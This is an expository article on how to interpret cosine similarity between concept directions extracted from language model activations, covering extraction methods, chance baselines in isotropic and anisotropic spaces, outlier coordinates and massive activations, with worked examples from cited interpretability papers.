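# Interpreting cosine similarity between concept directions in language models

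## Concept directions and the cosine between them

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers use it to compare concept directions, which are vectors they extract from a language model's internal state to represent concepts such as truth, refusal or positive sentiment. The right interpretation of a cosine depends on how the researchers made the vectors and on the shape of the space that contains them. These factors determine whether a cosine of 0.8 between two groups' honesty directions means that they found much the same thing, as it would naturally suggest. They also determine whether a cosine of 0.3 between directions for refusal and harmfulness means that the two are partly shared or largely separate.

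### Activations and the space they occupy

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the openly released Meta chat model studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

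Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, write as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

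where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ on its way into layer $l$. This running sum, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. The vector it holds at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions, or arrows, in that space. The evidence for it is mostly practical. A weighted sum of an activation's coordinates often predicts whether a text is true or positive, and steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, often changes the output in the expected way. Braun calls the strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions, "almost certainly false", and cites experiments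 on small recurrent networks in which different distances along an axis represent different classes of thing, not different amounts of one thing. Extracting and comparing directions requires only the weaker version, that some concepts are approximately directions.

Running a few thousand texts through a model and keeping one activation from each gives a cloud of points. The mean activation is the cloud's center, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes its shape. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ give the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together. The variance of the cloud along any unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. If the cloud were a ball, this variance would be the same for every $u$.

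For 4,096 coordinates the table has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a thousand or so examples. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had fewer examples than coordinates, so their estimate of Σ had no inverse and they had to add a constant to its diagonal. They also found that the average variance per coordinate, among examples of the same class, was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B at comparable depths, so raw values mean little when compared across models.

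### Four ways to extract a direction

The method that Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, describe as the most widely used is also the simplest. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

For refusal, Siu and colleagues use 180 harmful and 180 harmless instructions as the two groups. Braun uses 250 multiple-choice questions, each completed once with the answer that shows a behaviour (ten dollars now) and once with the answer that does not (a hundred dollars next week), and takes the average difference. A vector made this way is a difference direction, the average change in activations when the concept appears. It depends on the layer and token position where it is computed. Siu and colleagues compute a difference at each of the last five token positions in every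 layer, so a model with 32 layers has 160 candidate refusal directions.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled activations. It gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$ and converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. This is logistic regression, and the weight vector $w$ is the probe direction, which is used to read the concept off an activation. Linear discriminant analysis computes a closely related direction with a formula instead of training, $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes.

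Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no classifier. The first principal component of a set of activations is the line along which they vary most, and if the concept is the main thing that varies, that line is the concept direction. The result depends on which activations are used, and papers differ. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such methods, uses only the examples that contain the concept and subtracts their mean, so the component picks up whatever varies most among those examples, which may have little to do with the concept. *SteeringSafety* (2025), another benchmark, pools examples with and without the concept. The software framework *EasySteer* (2025) offers a version that works on the differences between paired examples. Linear artificial tomography, which both benchmarks include, pairs activations at random, scales each difference to length 1 and takes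 the first component of the scaled differences. Papers can call the result of any of these four computations "the PCA direction".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is the decoder vector of one latent and is a candidate concept direction.

### The cosine and how to picture it

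For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}} .$$

The vectors $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ have lengths 1 and 5 and dot product 4, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The component of $v$ along $u$ has squared length 16, which is 64% of $v$'s squared length of 25. This fraction is the cosine squared. The rest of $v$ is perpendicular to $u$.

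| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length along the other vector | Length at right angles, per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 64% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% | 0.99 |

As the squared column shows, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to another has only 9% of its squared length along that other vector, and even at 0.8 more than a third is orthogonal to it. Whether 0.3 is small depends on the cosines between unrelated vectors in the same space.

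The cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors and the probe's offset $b$. Doubling either vector leaves the cosine unchanged, which is convenient for comparing models whose activations differ in size. Sadeghi and Becker report typical lengths of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. But length matters when someone adds the vector to an activation, because a longer vector changes the activation more. The offset also matters for some uses. Two probes with the same weights and different offsets have a cosine of exactly 1 but can still classify many texts differently, and one of the steering methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the offset to decide which tokens to alter.

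The sign of the cosine is usually meaningful. A difference direction points from examples without the concept to examples with it, so a cosine of −0.8 between two such directions means that the two concepts move activations in roughly opposite directions. Principal components are the exception, because $v$ and $-v$ describe the line of greatest spread equally well. *EasySteer* fixes the sign by projecting both groups of examples onto the component and flipping it if the positive examples score lower on average. Without such a step, only the absolute value of the cosine is meaningful.

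### Cosines between activations, and cosines between directions

Papers use "cosine similarity" for both the cosine between two activations, or two mean activations, and the cosine between two extracted directions. These quantities behave quite differently.

*COSMIC* is a clear example of the former. Siu and colleagues look for the layers where refusal matters by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and they keep the 10% of layers where the cosine is lowest. They then choose among candidate directions by adding each one to the activations of harmless prompts and measuring the cosine between the result and the activations of harmful prompts. They also run the reverse test, removing the direction from the activations of harmful prompts and comparing the result with those of harmless ones. They defend the measure partly by arguing that it doesn't require a particular origin.

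That defence holds for difference directions, because a constant vector added to every activation cancels in the subtraction, but it does not hold for the activations themselves. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises the cosine to 0.995 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. Cyberey and colleagues first subtract the average activation of neutral prompts, because the zero point of the space may not be the neutral point for the concept. Siu and colleagues note that cosines between harmful and harmless prompts are abnormally high in Gemma-2-27B-IT, and suggest that a good refusal direction may be very hard to extract from it. They may be right, but a large component common to all of the model's activations would produce the same high cosines and leave the difference direction intact.

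Braun measures the cosine between the activation difference for each question and the average of those differences. This cosine measures how consistent one training set is, so it doesn't show whether two concepts agree either.

### Difference directions and probe directions

Two extracted directions are not always the same kind of direction. The clearest demonstration comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is.

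Their example has two measurement channels. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the difference direction is (1, 0) and the second channel carries no information about the class. The noise in the two channels is correlated, however, with the same covariance in both classes:

$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When noise pushes the first channel up, it tends to push the second down. A classifier can therefore use the second channel to cancel noise in the first. The best linear weights are proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative channel. They raise the correlation between score and class label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) are both correct directions for the same concept in the same data, and the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45.

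Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect for truth in language models. If the truth direction is not orthogonal to the direction of another feature that varies between statements, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the other feature to reduce interference, so they no longer point along the truth direction. Haufe and colleagues also show how to undo this tilt by multiplying the probe direction by the covariance matrix. In their example, $\Sigma_W$ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which is again the difference direction.

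How far apart the two kinds of direction end up in practice depends a good deal on the fitting. Sadeghi and Becker build a whole family between them,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

in which a large λ swamps the covariance and returns the difference direction, while a small λ lets the covariance tilt the result. The probe end of the family has a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference direction, across two concepts and three models. The best probe was never the best vector for steering, which favoured directions nearer to the difference of means. The 2026 study of open-ended generation, by contrast, found that logistic regression and the difference of means nearly coincide for compassion (average cosines of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen) and for honesty in Llama (0.94), with a lower 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, which its authors put down to more overlap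 between the two classes. So "the cosine between the probe and the mean difference" has no typical value that one could carry from one paper to the next.

The cosine between a difference direction and a probe direction is awkward to interpret because it depends on the units of each channel. Suppose the second channel in Haufe and colleagues' example is recorded on a scale that doubles its values. The difference direction stays at (1, 0), but the probe's weight on that channel must halve to give the same scores. The probe direction becomes (1, 1), and the cosine rises from 0.45 to 0.71, even though the classifier makes the same decisions.

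Interpreting a reported cosine therefore requires knowing the baseline, the inner product, and how precisely the directions were estimated. The baseline matters because cosines between directions that share no concept need not average zero or stay close to it. The inner product matters because whitening the activations, which rescales the space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, can change the cosine, as the change of units did. Precision can differ between estimation methods. In one comparison on English text, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found that difference directions from separate halves of the same data agreed at 0.858, while probe directions from the same halves agreed at only 0.516.

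## Mathematical results on how large a cosine arises by chance

Two unrelated vectors usually have a nonzero cosine, and its likely size depends on the space they are in. The easiest space to analyse is an isotropic one, where a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Most thresholds in published papers are derived from this case.

### Random directions in an isotropic space

Let $u$ and $v$ be independent random directions in $d$ dimensions, each of length 1. Rotating the whole space leaves the angle between them unchanged, so one can rotate it until $u$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this argument to get its baseline. Since $v$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, $v_1$ averages zero. The squares of $v$'s coordinates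 add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos^2(u,v)] = \frac{1}{d},$$

and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Only one of the two vectors has to be random. A carefully extracted truth direction has the same distribution of cosines with random directions as any other vector does.

The full distribution has a closed form. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, give the density as

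$$f(z) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\big((d-1)/2\big)}\,(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le z \le 1,$$

where Γ is the gamma function and the fraction in front only makes the total probability 1. The exponent comes from geometry. The unit vectors with $v_1 = z$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-z^2}$, whose surface shrinks as $(1-z^2)^{(d-2)/2}$. The slope of the large sphere at that height gives back a factor of $(1-z^2)^{-1/2}$. In three dimensions the exponent is 0 and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 2,046, and the density at 0.05 is already only 0.6% of its peak.

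Near zero, $\ln(1-z^2)$ is close to $-z^2$, so the density is approximately normal with variance $1/d$. The approximation is good even in low dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, found that the suitably rescaled angle is very close to normal in five or more dimensions. For exact probabilities, *ABID* (2020) gives an equivalent form that is easy to compute, in which $(1+\cos)/2$ follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(d-1)/2$.

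| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Two | Three | A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 8 |
| 1,536 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.077 | 12 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 19 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 27 |

At 4,096 dimensions, the exact probability that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±0.3 is around $10^{-85}$.

The normal limit also holds for vectors whose directions aren't uniformly random. *Axis Tour* (2024) proves it for any two vectors with independent coordinates, mean zero and finite variance, provided that no single product $x_i y_i$ dominates the dot product. Language models can violate the last condition badly, because some have a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest.

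### Why papers call 0.05 significant

Under a normal distribution, about 5% of random pairs fall more than two standard deviations from zero and 0.27% more than three. Papers use the corresponding cosines, $2/\sqrt{d}$ and $3/\sqrt{d}$, as rule-of-thumb thresholds. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compare steering vectors that should make a model mention, in its written reasoning, a hint from the prompt. They report a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for their models and conclude that any cosine beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. This is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560, the smallest they use, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

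Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, use the looser threshold $2/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.03, for models that produce both text and images. They extract one direction for a concept such as happy versus sad from text and another from images, then compare the two. In two of their three models, 30 of 42 combinations of concept and layer range exceed the threshold, compared with about one expected by chance in an isotropic space.

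This test can only rule out the hypothesis that at least one of the vectors points in a uniformly random direction, unrelated to the other. Few people believe that of a vector computed from a model's activations. A statistically significant cosine can also be small. In a large enough space, a cosine of 0.05 is significant, although only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

A cosine can pass this test easily and still be hard to interpret. In the smallest model Nguyen and colleagues studied, the vector for a hint about hacking the grader and the vector for an unethical insider tip have a cosine of −0.84, more than 40 isotropic standard deviations from zero. Both vectors are supposed to make the model acknowledge a hint, so it is unclear why they would point in roughly opposite directions, and the researchers report the value without interpreting it.

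### Chance cosines when some directions vary more

In an anisotropic space, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For a fixed $x$, the dot product $x \cdot y$ has variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. Averaging this over $x$ gives $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each vector's squared length averages $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. Dividing the first average by the product of the two squared lengths gives

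$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(x,y)] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances along the cloud's principal axes. Turned upside down, the last fraction is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $D$, and adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it.

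The typical size of a chance cosine is 1 over the square root of the participation ratio. The isotropic result is the special case in which the participation ratio equals $d$. With a participation ratio of 10, the typical size is 0.32, whether the model has 1,536 dimensions or 8,192. A cosine of 0.3 is then ordinary, and 0.8 is only about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. If the cloud were a ten-dimensional ball, the cosine of a random pair would exceed 0.3 in absolute value 37% of the time and 0.8 about 0.3% of the time.

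A single high-variance direction is enough to make the typical chance cosine much larger. If one of 4,096 dimensions has 1,365 times the variance of each of the others, it holds a quarter of the total variance. The participation ratio then falls from 4,096 to 16, and the formula's typical chance cosine rises from 0.016 to 0.25. As a rough rule, when one direction holds a share $s$ of the variance and the rest is spread thinly across many directions, the formula gives about $s$.

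The participation ratio is an average over directions. For a fixed unit vector $u$, the expected squared cosine with a random draw is about $u^\top\Sigma u / \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, the fraction of the total variance along $u$. In the example, the typical chance cosine is 0.5 for a vector along the dominant direction and 0.014 for one along any other axis. Two concept directions from the same layer can therefore have very different baselines.

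These results concern random draws, but they extend easily to the extracted directions that papers compare. Suppose we randomly assign texts to two groups of $n$ and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. The group means differ only by sampling noise, so the difference has mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma/n$. By the central limit theorem, it is also close to normal, even if single activations are not. The cosine between two such directions from separate texts therefore follows the formula above. The factor $2/n$ cancels, so collecting more texts doesn't shrink this baseline.

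Probe directions have a different chance baseline. With the formula for linear discriminant analysis, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, a coin-toss probe direction has covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the baseline depends on the participation ratio of the inverse matrix, and the directions in which activations vary least matter most. In the example with one dominant direction, the inverse has 4,095 equal eigenvalues and one that is nearly zero, which puts the typical chance cosine between probes back at 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 could therefore be unremarkable between two difference directions but far outside chance between two probes in the same layer of the same model. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, as Sadeghi and Becker do, moves the probe baseline back towards that of the difference direction.

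The approximation overestimates the typical cosine size when one eigenvalue dominates. It divides one average by another, which works well when all vectors have nearly the same length. With a dominant direction, the draws with the largest dot products are also the longest, and dividing by their lengths reduces those cosines. When one direction holds a quarter of the variance, integrating over the distribution gives a typical size of 0.19, while the formula gives 0.25. At half the variance, the values are 0.34 and 0.5. The distribution also stops looking normal, so a given number of standard deviations no longer corresponds to a fixed probability. As that direction's share of the variance approaches 1, the cosines cluster near −1 and 1.

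It is safer to compute cosines between many random pairs and look at their distribution. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) does this for text embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a word or passage. The histogram for whitened embeddings matched the normal curve with variance $1/d$. According to the paper, the variance should be larger for embeddings that are centred but not whitened, and its inverse gives an effective number of dimensions.

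Estimating the participation ratio from data has a bias of its own. Chun and colleagues show that for $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, the plain estimate $\hat\gamma$ of a true value $\gamma$ satisfies approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\right] \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

provided that the activations are centred and of uniform length and that all three numbers are large. For a language model the $1/Q$ term drops out, since a researcher can record every coordinate. The $1/P$ term comes from pairing each text with itself. The estimate amounts to averaging squared cosines over all $P^2$ pairs, and the $P$ self-pairs each contribute a 1.

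Siu and colleagues use 360 prompts to extract a refusal direction. With that many texts, a true participation ratio of 1,000 would be estimated as about 265, and the chance cosine as 0.061 instead of 0.032. The estimate for a true ratio of 10 would be almost unaffected. The bias therefore makes a space look more anisotropic than it is, and it exaggerates the chance cosine most where the chance cosine is small. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues removes most of the error by averaging only over terms whose indices all differ.

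The derivation also assumes a mean of zero, which raw activations may not have. In the middle layers of one model that Zeng and colleagues tested, random pairs of the same type have a cosine of about 0.75. Difference directions do not have this problem.

### The best match among many candidates

Researchers often search for the vector closest to the one they have. For example, someone with a probe direction for deception might look for the nearest decoder vector in a sparse autoencoder. The largest of many chance cosines is larger than a typical one.

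In an isotropic space, the probability that one random direction has a cosine above $t$ with a given vector is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $M$ independent candidates, the expected number above $t$ is $M$ times that, which falls to one at about

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}} .$$

For 16,384 random candidates in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine expected by chance is 0.07, more than four standard deviations above zero. A best match of 0.07 would therefore pass every threshold in the previous paragraphs even if the vectors were random. Siu and colleagues compute 160 candidate refusal directions for a 32-layer model. If those directions were random, the one nearest to another vector would still be expected to reach a cosine of 0.05 with it.

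Comparing every vector with every other raises the largest cosine expected by chance again, because $n$ vectors form about $n^2/2$ pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that the largest cosine among all pairs is about $\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$, or nearly 0.10 for 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The most negative cosine has about the same magnitude. The researchers wanted the result for statistics, where the same quantity measures how strong a spurious correlation can appear when someone tests many variables on few observations.

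Anisotropy lowers the effective dimension, so a search over many directions is much more likely to find a large cosine by chance. The square-root formula fails when its result is near or above 1, but the exact density still works. Among 16,384 random directions in ten dimensions, the one nearest a given vector has a cosine of about 0.9 with it.

### Why a significant cosine is weak evidence for a shared concept

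If a cosine of 0.3 easily passes the isotropic test and also passes the anisotropic one, the two directions share something, but it need not come from the concepts. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular. If the shared part makes up 30% of each vector's squared length, the cosine is exactly 0.3. The shared part could come from prompt formatting or from the positive examples tending to be longer, and the concepts themselves could be orthogonal.

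Huang and colleagues looked for incidental overlap between directions in neural retrievers, models that turn passages into vectors and rank them for a search query. Some of these models rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. The researchers computed one direction from irrelevant to relevant passages and another from human-written to machine-written ones. The cosines between the two exceeded $3/\sqrt{d}$ across datasets, even though being relevant and being machine-written are different concepts. The researchers attribute this to both directions partly reflecting surface properties such as fluency, because both relevant and machine-written passages tend to be more predictable to a language model.

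They also recognise that the isotropic baseline is an idealisation for these vectors, so they add a test that keeps the actual geometry. Each human passage has a machine-written counterpart, and the difference between their vectors gives one displacement. The test randomly flips the sign of each displacement and recomputes the averages and cosines, 1,000 times. The flips preserve every displacement's length and the axes along which displacements vary, and remove only the consistent orientation from human to machine. The test is therefore a practical form of the anisotropic baseline that doesn't require estimating eigenvalues. Their findings held under this test. But fluency also has a consistent orientation, so the test can't separate it from other systematic differences between the two kinds of text.

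To attribute a high cosine to a particular property, the comparison pairs have to share the incidental properties and lack only that one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, though for embeddings of whole responses rather than concept directions. An earlier paper had argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, and treated a cosine above 0.8 as convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which had a median cosine of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The earlier paper's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

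The counterpart for concept directions would be a set of directions for unrelated concepts, extracted at the same layer and token position from prompts with the same template. A cosine of 0.3 between the refusal and harmfulness directions means much more if the directions for unrelated concepts typically have cosines near 0.05 with each other than if they have cosines near 0.25.

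## Measurements of real activation spaces

Only measurement can show how anisotropic a real activation space is. Some of the best-known measurements use activations of ordinary words rather than concept directions.

### Unrelated words with cosines near 1

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran sentences through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and averaged the cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words in each layer. In an isotropic space the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers.

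Ethayarajh studied how much a word's activation depends on its sentence, and the high average cosine between random words affects how to interpret the measurements. Suppose the activations of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that the sentence hardly matters. But if two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of "dog" are less alike on average than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average, measured separately in each layer, from every similarity.

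The result suggested that activations occupy a narrow cone, as if all of the coordinates pushed them the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates were responsible. They used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the $i$-th term is the contribution of coordinate $i$. "All Bark and No Bite" (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied about 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the coordinate with the largest contribution had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation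 of 0.77. Older word vectors that ignore context, such as Word2Vec, had no dominant coordinate.

An outlier coordinate that is large but nearly constant raises every cosine by about the same amount and leaves their order intact, whereas one that varies a lot determines which pairs look similar. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained. In the last layer of XLNet, the remaining coordinates explained only 2.8% after one was deleted. In layer 11 of GPT-2, they explained 97% after one was deleted but 35% after three were. GPT-2's top coordinate was therefore nearly constant, while the next two affected which pairs looked similar.

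They also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. In those layers, a cosine between activations can therefore depend almost entirely on coordinates that have little influence on the model's predictions.

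Recent models also have high average cosines. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured cosines between unrelated English questions as a baseline for comparing questions that mix two languages. They represented each question by the average of its tokens' activations. Across ten models, the average cosine ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. All five Qwen models were above 0.90, and the two Llama models were near 0.87. Averaging over tokens probably raises these figures, because it cancels what is specific to each token and keeps what all tokens share.

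Park and colleagues correct for the average $\mu$ by replacing each cosine $s$ with $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$. The correction makes models more comparable, but it magnifies small errors when $\mu$ is near 1. A raw cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.95 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.52 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where an error of 0.01 in the raw cosine shifts the corrected value by almost 0.5.

### Where massive activations come from

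The most extreme outliers are massive activations. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, use the term for values whose magnitude is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In the Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models they studied, the largest values occur on the first token, always in the same few coordinates for each model, and hardly depend on the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, coordinate 458 averages about −9,057 and coordinate 2570 about −5,757. In Llama-3.1-8B, coordinates 788 and 1384 average about −300 and −275.

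These values first appear in the feed-forward part of the early layers. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the values persist through the middle of the model. Near the end, a feed-forward part writes a value of similar size and opposite sign into the same coordinate (about +9,178 in coordinate 458 of Qwen2.5-7B), which largely cancels the original. Directions extracted from a middle layer therefore come from activations in which the outliers are at full size.

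Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models and counted how many principal components cover a fixed share of the variance in each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components covered even 95%, and the number rose again only in the last few layers. Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 did not show this drop. The drop coincided with large outliers. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

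The contrast with Llama may come partly from the choice of tokens. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of each text, and the massive values fall on that marker. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia add no marker by default, so the values fall on the first word. Li and Subramani took activations at words, which would include the massive values in the other three models but not in Llama.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations do anything useful. Raman and colleagues replaced them with zeros or averages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing them at the output of the feed-forward part raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text from 6.9 to more than 21,000. Replacing them one step earlier, inside the feed-forward part, raised it only to about 7.1. They conclude that most massive activations are safe to remove at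 the earlier point. But they also report that the earlier replacement stops massive values from appearing at the output, so it is hard to see why replacing them at the output raises perplexity so much.

Changes to training can shrink the outliers. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained small models of 160 and 290 million parameters and measured the ratio of the average size of the largest coordinate to that of the median one. The ratio was 28.3 in the larger standard model. QK-normalisation, which normalises the vectors that attention compares, lowered it to 6.8 without noticeably worsening perplexity.

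Vemula also tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream is both a workspace and the source of the model's predictions. The test model had two streams, one that layers could overwrite and a protected one that supplied the predictions. An outlier still appeared in the protected stream, with a ratio of 7.0 and a strong concentration on the first token. Penalizing writes to that stream made the outlier appear in more layers. Vemula concludes that the outliers probably serve a function. For cosines, their size matters more than their purpose, and the size can differ fourfold between models that predict text about equally well. It is unclear whether this holds for models with billions of parameters.

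### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Difference directions can have a low cosine with each other even when activations have a high average cosine, because the subtraction cancels whatever all activations share. The average of 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B is therefore weak evidence about the cosine between a truth direction and a refusal direction in that model.

The variation in an outlier coordinate does not cancel. Suppose that two difference directions both have the value 3 in one coordinate. Their remaining coordinates form vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other. Each direction then has squared length $9 + 1 = 10$, and the cosine is

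$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{3\cdot 3 + 0}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9 .$$

The outlier coordinate contributes 0.9 to the cosine and all the others together contribute 0, so the cosine without that coordinate is 0. Timkey and van Schijndel's coordinate-by-coordinate breakdown works as well on concept directions as on activations, and it takes very little compute. If one or two coordinates contribute most of a reported cosine, that cosine mostly measures how the directions align in those coordinates.

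The shared component of 3 can come from sampling noise or from a systematic cause. If it comes from noise, its sign is as likely to differ between the two directions as to agree, so a cosine of −0.9 is as likely as 0.9, and larger datasets will shrink the component relative to a real class difference. If the cause is systematic, the component has the same sign every time and does not go away with more data.

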